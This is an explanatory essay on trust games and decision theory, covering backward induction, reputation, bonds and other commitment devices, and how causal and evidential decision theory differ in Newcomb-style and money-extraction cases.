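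Bob is not rational in Aumann's sense. In the actual situation, he knows that Ann would choose 3 over 0 if she had a second turn, so his plan to stop for 1 is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a more formal version of this example, which Halpern devised to illustrate Stalnaker's result.

Halpern also identifies a condition on belief revision that restores Aumann's conclusion. Roughly, a surprise must never make a player think some later behavior is possible if she had previously ruled it out. Bob violates this condition because he begins to worry that Ann might choose 0 over 3 only after her surprising move. So the dispute is about how people should revise their beliefs, and a mathematical proof can't settle it. I expect many sensible people would violate the condition after a surprise, since their predictions have just failed.

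### A defence for games that end when someone stops

Rabinowicz accepts much of the criticism but defends backward induction for games in which the backward-induction move at each point ends play, as it does in the centipede. He assumes that the players begin with a common belief in each other's rationality and keep it as long as nobody has made an irrational move. They may lose it after such a move.

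Suppose rational play could take the three-move game to Ann's second turn. Everyone's confidence would still be intact, and Ann would stop. Bob would have foreseen this and stopped on his own turn, so rational play can't reach Ann's second turn. Now suppose it could reach Bob's turn. His confidence would be intact too, so he would stop, and Ann would have foreseen that and stopped first. Rational play therefore ends on Ann's first turn.

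This meets the main objection, because it leaves open what Bob would think if Ann continued irrationally. He might decide that she was irrational and continue himself. But Ann can't rationally count on that reaction. If it were rational for her to continue, Bob would have no reason to doubt her rationality, and he would stop.

The restriction to games of this kind matters because stopping has a known payoff. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, play goes on whether a player cooperates or defects, so the value of either act depends on what the other player will think of it. The defence also depends on Ann's initial beliefs. If she starts with substantial doubt about whether Bob believes she is rational, the argument does not rule out continuing.

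### Why it matters who moves twice

Asheim and Brunnschweiler focus on what players can learn from an unexpected move. Bob can draw conclusions about Ann's second choice from her first because the same person makes both. Suppose a third player, Carol, takes Ann's second turn and has the same payoffs as Ann. If Ann continues, Bob may decide that she is irrational, but he learns nothing about Carol. He still expects Carol to take 4 rather than 3, so he would stop. Ann foresees this and stops first.

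Asheim and Brunnschweiler turn this into a procedure for eliminating strategies. A player may be certain that something won't happen while still treating it as possible, so he still has beliefs to act on if it does. His beliefs about different opponents must be independent of each other. In the version with Carol, the first round of elimination removes her option of continuing, the second removes Bob's, and the third removes Ann's. With only Ann and Bob, elimination stops after the first round, which removes Ann's plan to continue twice. Bob may still be certain at the start that Ann will stop at once, yet think it likely that she will continue again if she surprises him by continuing. He may therefore stop or continue, and Ann may rationally do either on her first turn.

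Whenever each player moves only once and payoff ties don't complicate matters, the procedure gives the backward-induction answer. The trust game is of this kind. The doubts about backward induction apply only to longer games, so the paradox doesn't undermine the prediction that the first mover will refuse to trust.

### What causal decision theory leaves open

If Bob follows CDT, he continues when r is above one third and stops when it is below. But CDT does not determine what r should be after Ann makes a move to which he had given a probability of zero. The usual formula for updating on evidence would require him to divide by zero.

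Ann needs an answer as well, because her act causes Bob to see something. How he would revise his beliefs is one of the facts that determine the consequences of continuing. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, makes a similar point about deliberation in general. A player has to consider the causal effects of her possible acts and also what others might believe about those effects. So CDT makes no prediction about a long game until someone adds a theory of belief revision, and the reasonable theories disagree. (Fourny and colleagues avoid the problem by considering players who correctly foresee the outcome and so are never surprised.)

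Rosenthal suggested giving up the search for a general answer. He proposed that a player treat later players' moves like chance events, assign probabilities to them by judgement, and work backwards. He had asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on another player. If they gambled, the other player would choose whether both got nothing or they got a million dollars and he got one dollar. Most people would have settled for a sure sum of less than a million, even when Rosenthal told them that the other player was very sensible, so they didn't treat his rationality as absolutely dependable.

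Small doubts of this kind can grow as a player reasons backwards. In one of Rosenthal's examples, a player chooses the better of two options with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in utility, up to a maximum of 1. The last player gains 1 by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.9. The player before him gets 8 by stopping and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 by continuing. The difference is 0.7, so she stops with probability 0.78. One move earlier, stopping is worth 9 and continuing about 8.66, so the probability of stopping falls to about 0.64. Players are certain to continue at moves far enough from the end. The exact rule is arbitrary, as Rosenthal admits, but any rule that makes mistakes more likely when they lose less can have this effect. The effect may partly explain why laboratory centipede games seldom end as backward induction predicts.

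### Reputation when the end is in sight

Hume thought that people keep promises because they will need others to trust them again. Backward induction threatens this remedy too if everyone knows how many dealings there will be. The economist Reinhard Selten showed how with the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If it opens, the chain store can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them 0 each. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain store shares. A price war in the town before would therefore not deter the last rival, so the chain store shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Every rival opens, and the chain store makes 40 in total instead of the 100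 it would make if they all stayed out.

Selten accepted the logic but said he would fight the early rivals if he were the chain store. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "I would be very surprised if it failed to work." In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained how such behavior could be rational. They studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Even a slight chance of such a commitment can make cooperation worthwhile for most of the game.

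For a simpler example, suppose that one second mover plays the trust game ten times with the standard payoffs, each time with a new first mover who has seen all the earlier rounds. There is a 10 percent chance that she is honest and always repays, perhaps because betrayal would make her feel too guilty. Otherwise she is selfish and cares only about her total payoff. She knows which type she is, but the first movers don't, and all of this is common knowledge.

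In round ten a selfish second mover will betray, because there are no later rounds in which a good reputation could help her. That round's first mover will therefore trust her only if he thinks she is at least 50 percent likely to be honest.

If she betrays in round nine, she gets 2 but reveals that she is selfish, so she gets nothing in round ten. If she repays, she gets 1 now and another 2 if the last first mover trusts her. Suppose that the first movers still think she is probably selfish. She can't repay with certainty in equilibrium, because then repayment would be no evidence of honesty and the last first mover would refuse to trust her. She can't betray with certainty either, because then repayment would prove her honest, and she could get 1 + 2 = 3 by repaying. Instead, she repays just often enough for a repayment to raise the probability that she is honest to exactly 50 percent.

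If the second mover has a 25 percent probability of being honest at the start of round nine, she has to repay one third of the time when she is selfish. Out of 100 second movers, the 25 honest ones repay and so do 25 of the 75 selfish ones, so half of those who repay are honest. That gives the first mover in round ten the 50 percent probability of honesty he needs to trust her. The first mover in round nine also has a 50 percent chance of repayment, which is just enough for him to trust her, so he needs to put only a 25 percent probability on her honesty.

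The required probability halves again with each earlier round, to 12.5 percent in round eight and 6.25 percent in round seven. A 10 percent chance that she is honest is therefore enough for trust in the first seven rounds. As long as every first mover has trusted her and she has always repaid, play goes as follows:

| Round | Probability that she is honest | Chance that the first mover trusts | Chance that a selfish second mover repays |
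|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 9 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

From round eight on, each first mover is indifferent and trusts half the time, which makes a selfish second mover indifferent between repaying and betraying in the round before. Trust ends for good once she betrays or a first mover stays out. Her expected payoff is 8, with 1 from each of the first six rounds and a total of 2 from the remaining rounds. If she betrayed in round one, she would get 2 and nothing afterwards.

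Everyone in this example follows CDT. A selfish second mover repays in the early rounds because repaying causes later first movers to trust her. The example also avoids most of the problem of how to interpret unexpected moves. Nobody expects a betrayal in the first six rounds, but only a selfish player would commit one, so the first movers would infer from a betrayal that the second mover is selfish.

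The length of the unreliable period at the end depends on how much doubt there is about whether the second mover is selfish, not on how long the game lasts. If the chance that she is honest is 1 percent, a selfish second mover repays for certain until the last seven rounds. If the chance is one in a million, she repays for certain until the last twenty, so in a game of a thousand rounds she repays in the first 980. If everyone is certain that she is selfish, backward induction applies in full and nobody ever trusts her. A theorist who assumes perfect common knowledge of the players' payoffs as a harmless simplification could therefore be wrong about almost all of a long game.

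The doubt has to be of the right kind. A small chance that the second mover is spiteful, and would betray trust even when this left her worse off, would give a selfish second mover no good reputation to protect. The calculation also assumes that the first movers know exactly how often a selfish player would repay at each stage, which real people could hardly work out.

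## Binding oneself before the other player moves

A second mover who plays only once, against someone who knows her payoffs, has no reputation to protect. She can still win his trust if she can change her own payoffs before he chooses. Suppose she deposits a bond worth b units of utility, which she will lose if she betrays him. Betrayal is then worth 2 - b to her and repaying is still worth 1, so she does better by repaying if b is greater than 1. A first mover who sees a bond this large and knows that she follows causal decision theory (CDT) will trust her, and both will get 1 instead of 0.

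CDT recommends that she post the bond because doing so causes the first mover to trust her, and she gets the deposit back when she repays. If the bond costs her c to set up, posting it is worth 1 - c and not posting it is worth 0, so she gains whenever c is less than 1.

The bond has to be larger if a betrayer might escape the penalty. If she would lose it only with probability e, she loses e × b on average by betraying, so b must be above 1/e. With a court that catches half of all betrayals, for example, the bond must be above 2. If enforcement is certain and the first mover receives the lost bond as compensation, a bond above 1 also insures him, provided each unit is worth as much to him as to her. He could then trust her without knowing anything about her payoffs or how she makes decisions.

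When players move in turn, only the second mover has to bind herself. *Commitment Problems* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, contrasts this with cases where people harm each other directly, in which everyone must be able to commit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous choices, both players need enforceable promises, but if they choose in turn, it is enough for the second to promise to return cooperation.

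### Contracts, third parties and lost options

The economist Thomas Schelling made such devices a central topic in the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. This right is useful to a company, even though it sounds undesirable, because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

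In his best-known example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment can fail because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

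A second mover's bond has the same weak point if an outsider holds it. Suppose the payoffs are in money. Once the first mover has trusted her, she would gain 1 by betraying him, so she might offer the holder half a unit to release her. The holder gains nothing by refusing, since she would then repay the first mover and take back her deposit. He needs another reason to refuse, such as a business that depends on never making exceptions. The problem disappears if only the first mover can release her, because he would lose 2 if she betrayed him and she would gain only 1, so she can't offer him enough.

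A player can make betrayal impossible instead of penalizing it. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence but can't make the promise believable. One way out is to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The prisoner is the second mover here, and the evidence against him is his bond.

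These devices all require that somebody can tell whether the second mover has kept her promise. An employer can't observe effort directly, so he may have to pay a commission on sales, even though sales also depend on luck. Schelling finds it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Who can commit, and how firmly, depends mostly on local institutions.

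He also suggests splitting an exchange into small parts. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, they can take turns making small contributions, so that neither ever risks more than one contribution. This limits the damage from betrayal but doesn't bind anyone. Backward induction still applies if both people know that the other is selfish and how many contributions there will be.

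The responder in the ultimatum game could also use a bond to make her threat to reject low offers believable, but a proposer who foresaw this might hurry to commit first.

### Commitment in a causal game

A causal game represents a game as a network of variables, with arrows showing how they depend on one another. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use networks with one variable for each player's act and another for the rule that produces it. Normally a player's rule depends on her payoffs and on what the others will do. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge model commitment as an intervention that cuts the rule off from these influences and sets it to a fixed value. Any player who can see the intervention then chooses a best reply to it.

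In their example a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, top is better for the leader by 1 whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If she instead commits to randomise, playing top with probability one half, the follower still prefers right and she averages 3.5. Her best commitment is to play top with probability two thirds. The follower is then indifferent between left and right, and the leader averages about 3.67 if the follower plays right.

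Secret commitment is worse than useless in this game. A follower who doesn't know that the leader has committed to bottom plays left, which leaves the leader with 1. (Mishra and colleagues give her payoff as 2 in this case, but bottom against left pays 1 in their own example.)

In the trust game, the second mover is the one who gains by committing. If an intervention sets her rule to "repay if trusted" and the first mover sees it, his best reply is to trust. If he doesn't see it, he stays out, and she gains nothing from whatever she gave up to commit.

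Randomising would also help her, but he would get less. He trusts as long as the probability of repayment is above one half. If she could commit to repaying just over half the time, she would average almost 1.5, and he would get barely more than the 0 he gets by staying out. A bond of more than 1 wouldn't work, since it makes her repay every time. She would need a device that he could see was random, and a first mover willing to trust for a negligible gain.

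### Changing one's own decision rule

Suppose that no court or bond is available, but the second mover can take a pill that will make her repay trust. The first mover then meets her and predicts what she would do, with reading accuracy a, and trusts her only if he expects her to repay. If she takes the pill, he trusts her with probability a and she gets 1 when he does, so the pill is worth a. If she doesn't take it, he trusts her by mistake with probability 1 - a and she gets 2, so refusing is worth 2(1 - a). CDT tells her to take the pill if a is above two thirds. At 90 percent accuracy, she expects 0.9 with the pill and 0.2 without it. (Whether she could get the same result merely by resolving to repay is a separate dispute.)

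A similar calculation applies to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the player, like the second mover, sees what the predictor has done before she chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of someone who would take both boxes at $11,000, which corresponds to a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. A binding commitment to take one box if the million is there raises this to $990,010. Followers of CDT and of evidential decision theory (EDT) would both make the commitment if they could do so before the prediction.

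The timing matters because CDT counts only what the commitment can influence. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a contract that binds a player to take one box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the prediction. A follower of CDT would therefore sign it. If the same contract took effect an hour after the prediction, signing would cost her $1,000 and bring her no benefit.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* considers a CDT agent that can write the code of its successor. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent. In the trust game, the pill that CDT recommends would similarly make the second mover repay only some first movers. She would repay one who judged her character after she took the pill. She would betray one who relied on a report written the year before, even if the report correctly predicted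 everything she would do, including taking the pill.

Some predictions rest on facts so old that the player can never change herself in time to affect them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor who relies on the player's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends taking both boxes at every point in her life. In a similar example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a researcher steals an agent's original source code, studies it to predict whether the agent would give in to blackmail, and then decides whether to blackmail it. Before the researcher decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. A CDT agent sees no point in doing so, because rewriting itself cannot change the old code the researcher is studying.

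Critics think it is arbitrary to treat two equally accurate predictions differently because of their dates. A causal decision theorist can answer that the date matters because it determines whether the change has any effect, and that giving something up for a change with no effect is a waste. The same disagreement divides people over Newcomb's problem, so it gives neither side a new argument. In practice, CDT supports a good deal of trust when people judge each other on recent evidence, but very little when they judge on evidence that was fixed long ago. Programs that can show each other their code are a special case of judging on recent evidence.

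### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

Someone who buys a bond restricts her later choice because she knows that choice would otherwise spoil the deal. A follower of CDT may want to restrict a later choice even when no deal is at stake. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs a case in which she pays to avoid an offer she could simply turn down.

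The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, and his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 - $1 = -$0.25, so under EDT he should buy nothing.

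Under CDT, he should buy a box. The boxes are already packed, so he uses his current probabilities for what is in them, without adjusting for what his purchase would reveal. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 3 - 1 = 0.5, compared with 0 for buying neither. Once he has paid, he takes his choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

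In the two-stage version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He cannot bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, but he knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box. On Monday he evaluates that purchase as he would anyone else's, so he expects it to lose 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, expecting to save 5. This is a certain loss, which he could have avoided by refusing on both days.

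The trouble comes from Tuesday's choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

Whether a commitment device solves the problem depends on when the buyer can use it. A device on Monday would save him the 20 cents, since he would no longer fear a choice he couldn't control. But because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, CDT would have him commit to buying whichever box seemed more likely to be full, rather than to refusing the boxes. He would commit to refusing only if he could do so before she made her prediction.

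### Can the buyer escape?

The seller needs little accuracy to make a profit, which matters if a defender of CDT doubts that anyone could predict the buyer so well. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can profit by putting between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes instead of $3. People are often predictable even when being predictable hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

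The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller couldn't foresee the result, he would gain 0.5 × $3 - $1 = $0.50 on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer the toss, since it can't be worth more to him than the better of the two boxes. The seller could also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she saw one, and a buyer who knew this would go back to choosing for himself.

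Another defence is that people often have good reason to see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT stops wanting to be bound to taking one box after the prediction, because she can no longer influence the contents. The second mover in the trust game has no reason to be bound once the first mover has trusted her. Followers of EDT also change their minds when they see into a transparent box. But nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday in the two-stage offer, so Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the buyer's inconsistency much harder to excuse.

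Another option is to change CDT so that the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to before his first decision. He then keeps his 20 cents on Monday but still buys a box on Tuesday. The change also has a strange effect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor scans someone's brain on Friday and presents her with the problem on Saturday. If she had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, her first decision came before the scan, and the revised theory tells her to take one box. It is hard to see why a decision about a peppermint should affect what she ought to do on Saturday.

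A more promising change is to drop the assumption that the buyer assigns a single probability to each box being full. He might take seriously two sets of probabilities, one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by whichever set makes it look worse. He would then buy nothing. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on any set of probabilities.

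### Newcomb Insurance

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised another two-stage case, which Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, discusses at length. The player first faces a version of Newcomb's problem where the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box. Before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her totals are:

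| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | -$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | -$25 |

The predictor is almost always right, so she will bet "right" when the time comes. Knowing this, she may take either one box or two, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. Whatever the prediction was, she would have made $50 more by taking two boxes and betting "wrong" than by taking one and betting "right", and $50 more by taking one box and betting "wrong" than by taking two and betting "right". CDT therefore leads her to a pair of acts that she knows is worse than another pair.

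This is awkward for causal decision theorists, because their simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that nobody should choose an act she knows is worse than an available alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts. If CDT violates the principle for sequences, its defenders can't rely on it for single acts.

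### Which kinds of consistency to keep

Schwarz replies that a player following the principle for single acts should make the most of what she controls now, which doesn't include her later acts. She should treat those as she would treat someone else's. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma also do worse than if both had cooperated, but this doesn't show that either chose badly.

Schwarz shows in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that whether a rational player can always carry out a rational plan depends on the version of CDT. He argues that any sensible version allows an option only if it still looks best to someone who expects to take it. If CDT allows every option that passes this test, a player who has begun a rational plan may always rationally continue it, and apart from some unusual cases she can also carry it out step by step. Schwarz prefers a stricter version, which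 allows only the best of the options that pass and guarantees neither result.

His counterexample to the second principle adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance. The player may let a coin toss decide how many boxes she takes, and the predictor can't foresee the result. If she could settle both stages at once, she couldn't stick with taking one box and betting "right", because she would see that taking two and betting "wrong" pays more. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75 on average if the box is as likely to be full as empty. If she has to choose one stage at a time, she can take one box, knowing that she will bet "right", and leave with $125. Being able to bind her later choice would therefore leave her worse off. The bond in the trust game doesn't have this drawback, because it works by changing what the first mover does.

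Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* examines a case that is harder to dismiss. A player chooses among three boxes, A, B and C, after a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time has filled them. If the predictor expected A, B contains $100 and C contains a bill for $100. The other predictions follow the same pattern in a circle, with the money in the box after the predicted one and the bill in the box after that. The player picks A, and an assistant then offers to let her switch to B for $60, with C no longer available. Under CDT, B is now worth $70 more to her than A, however likely she thinks she is to switch. She pays, although she could have picked B for nothing. If she had picked B, the assistant would have offered her C on the same terms, so she loses $60 on average whatever she picks first.

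Gallow believes that causal decision theorists can keep two attractive principles despite this. One is that adding an irrelevant option should never make a bad choice acceptable. The other is that if a player may pass over an option when all the options are available, she may also pass over it when she has to choose among the rest later. Gallow argues that the case violates neither, because C is relevant to the choice between A and B. B is better than A, but A is better than C and C is better than B, so adding C creates an indirect reason to prefer A.

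Gallow accepts that the player still loses money, and calls this an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". A person who can't bind her future self is like a group of people who can't make agreements, and a series of individually rational choices can ruin either. On this view, the player's earlier and later selves are in much the same position as Hume's two farmers.

In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow suggested that the three-box case also violates the principle that a player may always continue a rational plan. Schwarz answered that, strictly, the player has no plan to choose, since each plan looks worse than another as soon as she settles on it. He agreed that the case was worrying and that a looser form of the principle, about what she may do rather than what she may decide on, appeared to fail.

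Both philosophers give up the idea that a series of rational choices must add up to a good plan. This explains why the buyer pays on Monday, since he is protecting himself from his Tuesday self as he would from another person. It doesn't help with the original offer of two boxes, where he makes only one choice and, once he has made it, still expects to lose money. Gallow rejects the standard form of CDT partly because of choices that look worse once made, and defends a weaker rule that applies only when one of two options looks better whichever the player takes. That rule requires neither buying a box nor refusing.

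## How evidential decision theory changes the prediction

A bond works by changing the second mover's payoffs. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the payoffs stay the same, but a player can treat her own choice as evidence about the other player. Whether this makes trust possible depends on what each player has already seen when she chooses.

### The first mover

The first mover chooses before seeing what the second mover does. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she would repay him. He also thinks she reasons much as he does, so if he trusts her, the chance that she would repay is 0.7. EDT uses this conditional probability, so trusting is worth 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the 0.3, because trusting her does not turn her into someone who would repay, so trusting is worth 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4. Staying out is worth 0 under either theory, so he should trust her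 according to EDT and stay out according to CDT.

The overall chance of 0.3 that she would repay is an average of the chance if he trusts her and the chance if he doesn't, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to do each. For example, if he is one-third sure that he will trust her, and the chance that she would repay is 0.7 if he does, then the chance must be 0.1 if he doesn't, since 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

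This makes CDT's advice depend on what the first mover expects himself to do. As he becomes more confident that he will trust her, the overall chance of repayment rises towards 0.7. It reaches one half when he is two-thirds sure, and beyond that point CDT recommends trusting too. EDT values trusting at 0.4 however confident he is. A first mover who starts out strongly inclined to trust can therefore do so under either theory.

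Trusting can also be evidence that the second player won't repay. The first player may know that swindlers seek out people who trust easily, and so put the chance of repayment at 0.6 overall but at only 0.4 given that he trusts. Trusting then has an expected value of 0.2 under CDT and -0.2 under EDT.

The two theories agree if his choice gives him no evidence about her. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for artificial agents that predict their own acts as well as their surroundings. Such an agent, if it follows EDT, behaves just like a conventional agent when its initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about everything else.

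### A second mover who answers in advance

Now suppose the second mover has to write "repay" or "betray" on a card before she learns whether the first mover has trusted her, and what she writes binds her. He has already predicted what she will write, with reading accuracy a, and has trusted her if he predicted "repay".

If she writes "repay", the chance that he trusted her is a, so repaying is worth a × 1 = a under EDT. If she writes "betray", the chance that he trusted her is 1 - a, so betraying is worth 2(1 - a). Repaying is better when a > 2(1 - a), or a > 2/3.

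| Reading accuracy | Value of "repay" | Value of "betray" | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Betray |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Betray |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Repay |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Repay |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Repay |

CDT gave the same values as EDT when the choice was whether to take a pill that makes her repay, because she could take the pill before he read her. She fills in the card afterwards, when it can no longer influence him. If t is her probability that he has trusted her, CDT values "repay" at t and "betray" at 2t, so she should betray if there is any chance that he has trusted her.

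The threshold of 2/3 depends on how much betrayal pays. If betrayal pays T and repayment pays 1, EDT favours repaying when a is above T / (T + 1), which is about 52 percent when T is 1.1 and 90 percent when T is 9. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that problems with this structure are common, because employers try to predict whether employees are trustworthy and spouses whether their partners will be faithful. They add that the predictor may need to be only slightly better than chance if the stakes are high enough. In the standard trust game, the predictor has to be considerably more accurate than that.

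The calculation also assumes that the first mover acts on his reading of the second mover. At 80 percent accuracy, he has reason to do so only if he thinks that between 20 and 80 percent of second movers repay. If he thinks fewer than 20 percent do, even someone who looks honest to him is more likely than not to betray, so he trusts nobody. If he thinks more than 80 percent do, he trusts everybody. In either case, what she writes is no evidence of whether he trusted her, so under EDT she should betray. If a first mover knew that every second mover wrote "repay", he would trust them all without reading them, and they would no longer have a reason to write it.

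### Once she has seen the trust

In the ordinary trust game there is no card, and the second mover chooses after seeing that the first mover has trusted her. The probability that he trusted her is now 1 whether she repays or betrays:

P(trust | repay, trust seen) = P(trust | betray, trust seen) = 1

Once she has observed what he did, her own act gives her no further evidence about it. Under EDT, she therefore compares 1 for repaying with 2 for betraying, and she betrays, as she would under CDT.

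His accuracy no longer matters unless it is perfect. If he is 99 percent accurate, her betrayal would mean that he had made a rare mistake, but the mistake would be in her favour. If he is perfectly accurate, she would give betrayal a probability of zero after seeing his trust, and EDT's formula would require her to divide by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring an agent to give every act it might take a probability above zero.

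A second mover who follows EDT would pay to use the card, just as a follower of EDT would pay to keep the contents of Newcomb's opaque box hidden. If the first mover reads her with 90 percent accuracy, she expects a payoff of 0.9 with the card and 0.2 without it, so she would pay up to 0.7. A second mover who follows CDT would pay nothing, since she would write "betray" anyway.

The card would also make a bond less valuable to a follower of EDT. Suppose a bond would make the first mover certain to trust her, so that she gets 1. With the card she already expects 0.9, so the bond is worth at most 0.1 to her. Without the card it is worth up to 0.8 to her, the same as to a follower of CDT.

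If the first mover knows that the second mover has the standard payoffs, follows EDT and will see his trust before she chooses, he knows that she will betray him. The probability that she repays him is then zero even given that he trusts her, so trusting is worth -1 and he stays out. It doesn't help that she reasons as he does, because he would betray too in her position. Two followers of EDT who know this about each other get 0 each, like two followers of CDT.

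His trust can raise the probability of repayment to 0.7 only if he is unsure what she wants or how she chooses. *Evidential Equilibria*, by al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2015), attributes evidential reasoning to people who are similarly uncertain. When they don't know what others will do in a game played once, they often treat their own acts as evidence about like-minded players.

### Acts or whole plans as evidence

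The card and the ordinary game differ in when the second mover chooses. A further question is whether she should count only her next act as evidence or her whole plan. Everitt and colleagues raise it for an agent that alternates between acting and observing, in a world with a hidden state, such as a prediction, that the agent cannot see. They find that EDT has two natural extensions to a series of choices and CDT has only one. The three rules use different probabilities for the next observation:

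- Action-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act)
- Policy-evidential: P(next observation | history, next act and all planned later acts)
- Causal: P(next observation | history, do(next act))

The "do" means that the agent treats the act as an intervention, cut off from whatever would normally cause it. The act can still have effects, but it isn't evidence about the hidden state. Past acts can count as evidence under all three rules.

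A policy-causal rule would also intervene on the planned later acts, but Everitt and colleagues prove that these extra interventions make no difference. An intervention tomorrow can't affect what the agent observes today, and because it is an intervention, it isn't evidence about that observation either. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* draws a related distinction between what a theory varies (an act or a policy) and what it holds fixed.

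The two evidential rules disagree in an example about a parasite that infects half the population and makes people more likely to pet cats. The illness lowers utility by 10 units. Seeing a doctor prevents it but lowers utility by 4, so the visit is worthwhile if the chance of falling ill is above 40 percent. An agent who stays at home is certain to meet a kitten if he is healthy and has a one in five chance if he is infected. Infected people pet the kitten 80 percent of the time and healthy people 20 percent. Under both rules, the agent would leave the kitten alone, since petting it would be evidence that he is infected.

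Under the action-evidential rule, leaving the kitten alone counts as evidence against illness only once he has met it. He puts his overall chance of illness at about 43 percent and goes to the doctor. Under the policy-evidential rule, his plan to leave any kitten alone already counts as evidence against illness, which lowers the chance to about 35 percent, so he stays at home.

Now take a second mover who faces a first mover with 90 percent accuracy and initially thinks there is an even chance that he will trust her. To make her plan observable in every case, suppose that if he stays out, someone asks her what she would have done and she answers honestly. The three rules then give these values:

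| When she evaluates the plan | Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before he moves | Repay if trusted | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Before he moves | Betray if trusted | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| After she sees his trust | Repay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After she sees his trust | Betray | 2 | 2 | 2 |

(Without the question, the policy-evidential values before he moves would be about 0.47 for repaying and 0.18 for betraying. Everitt and colleagues count only acts that take place as evidence, and a second mover whom nobody trusts never acts.)

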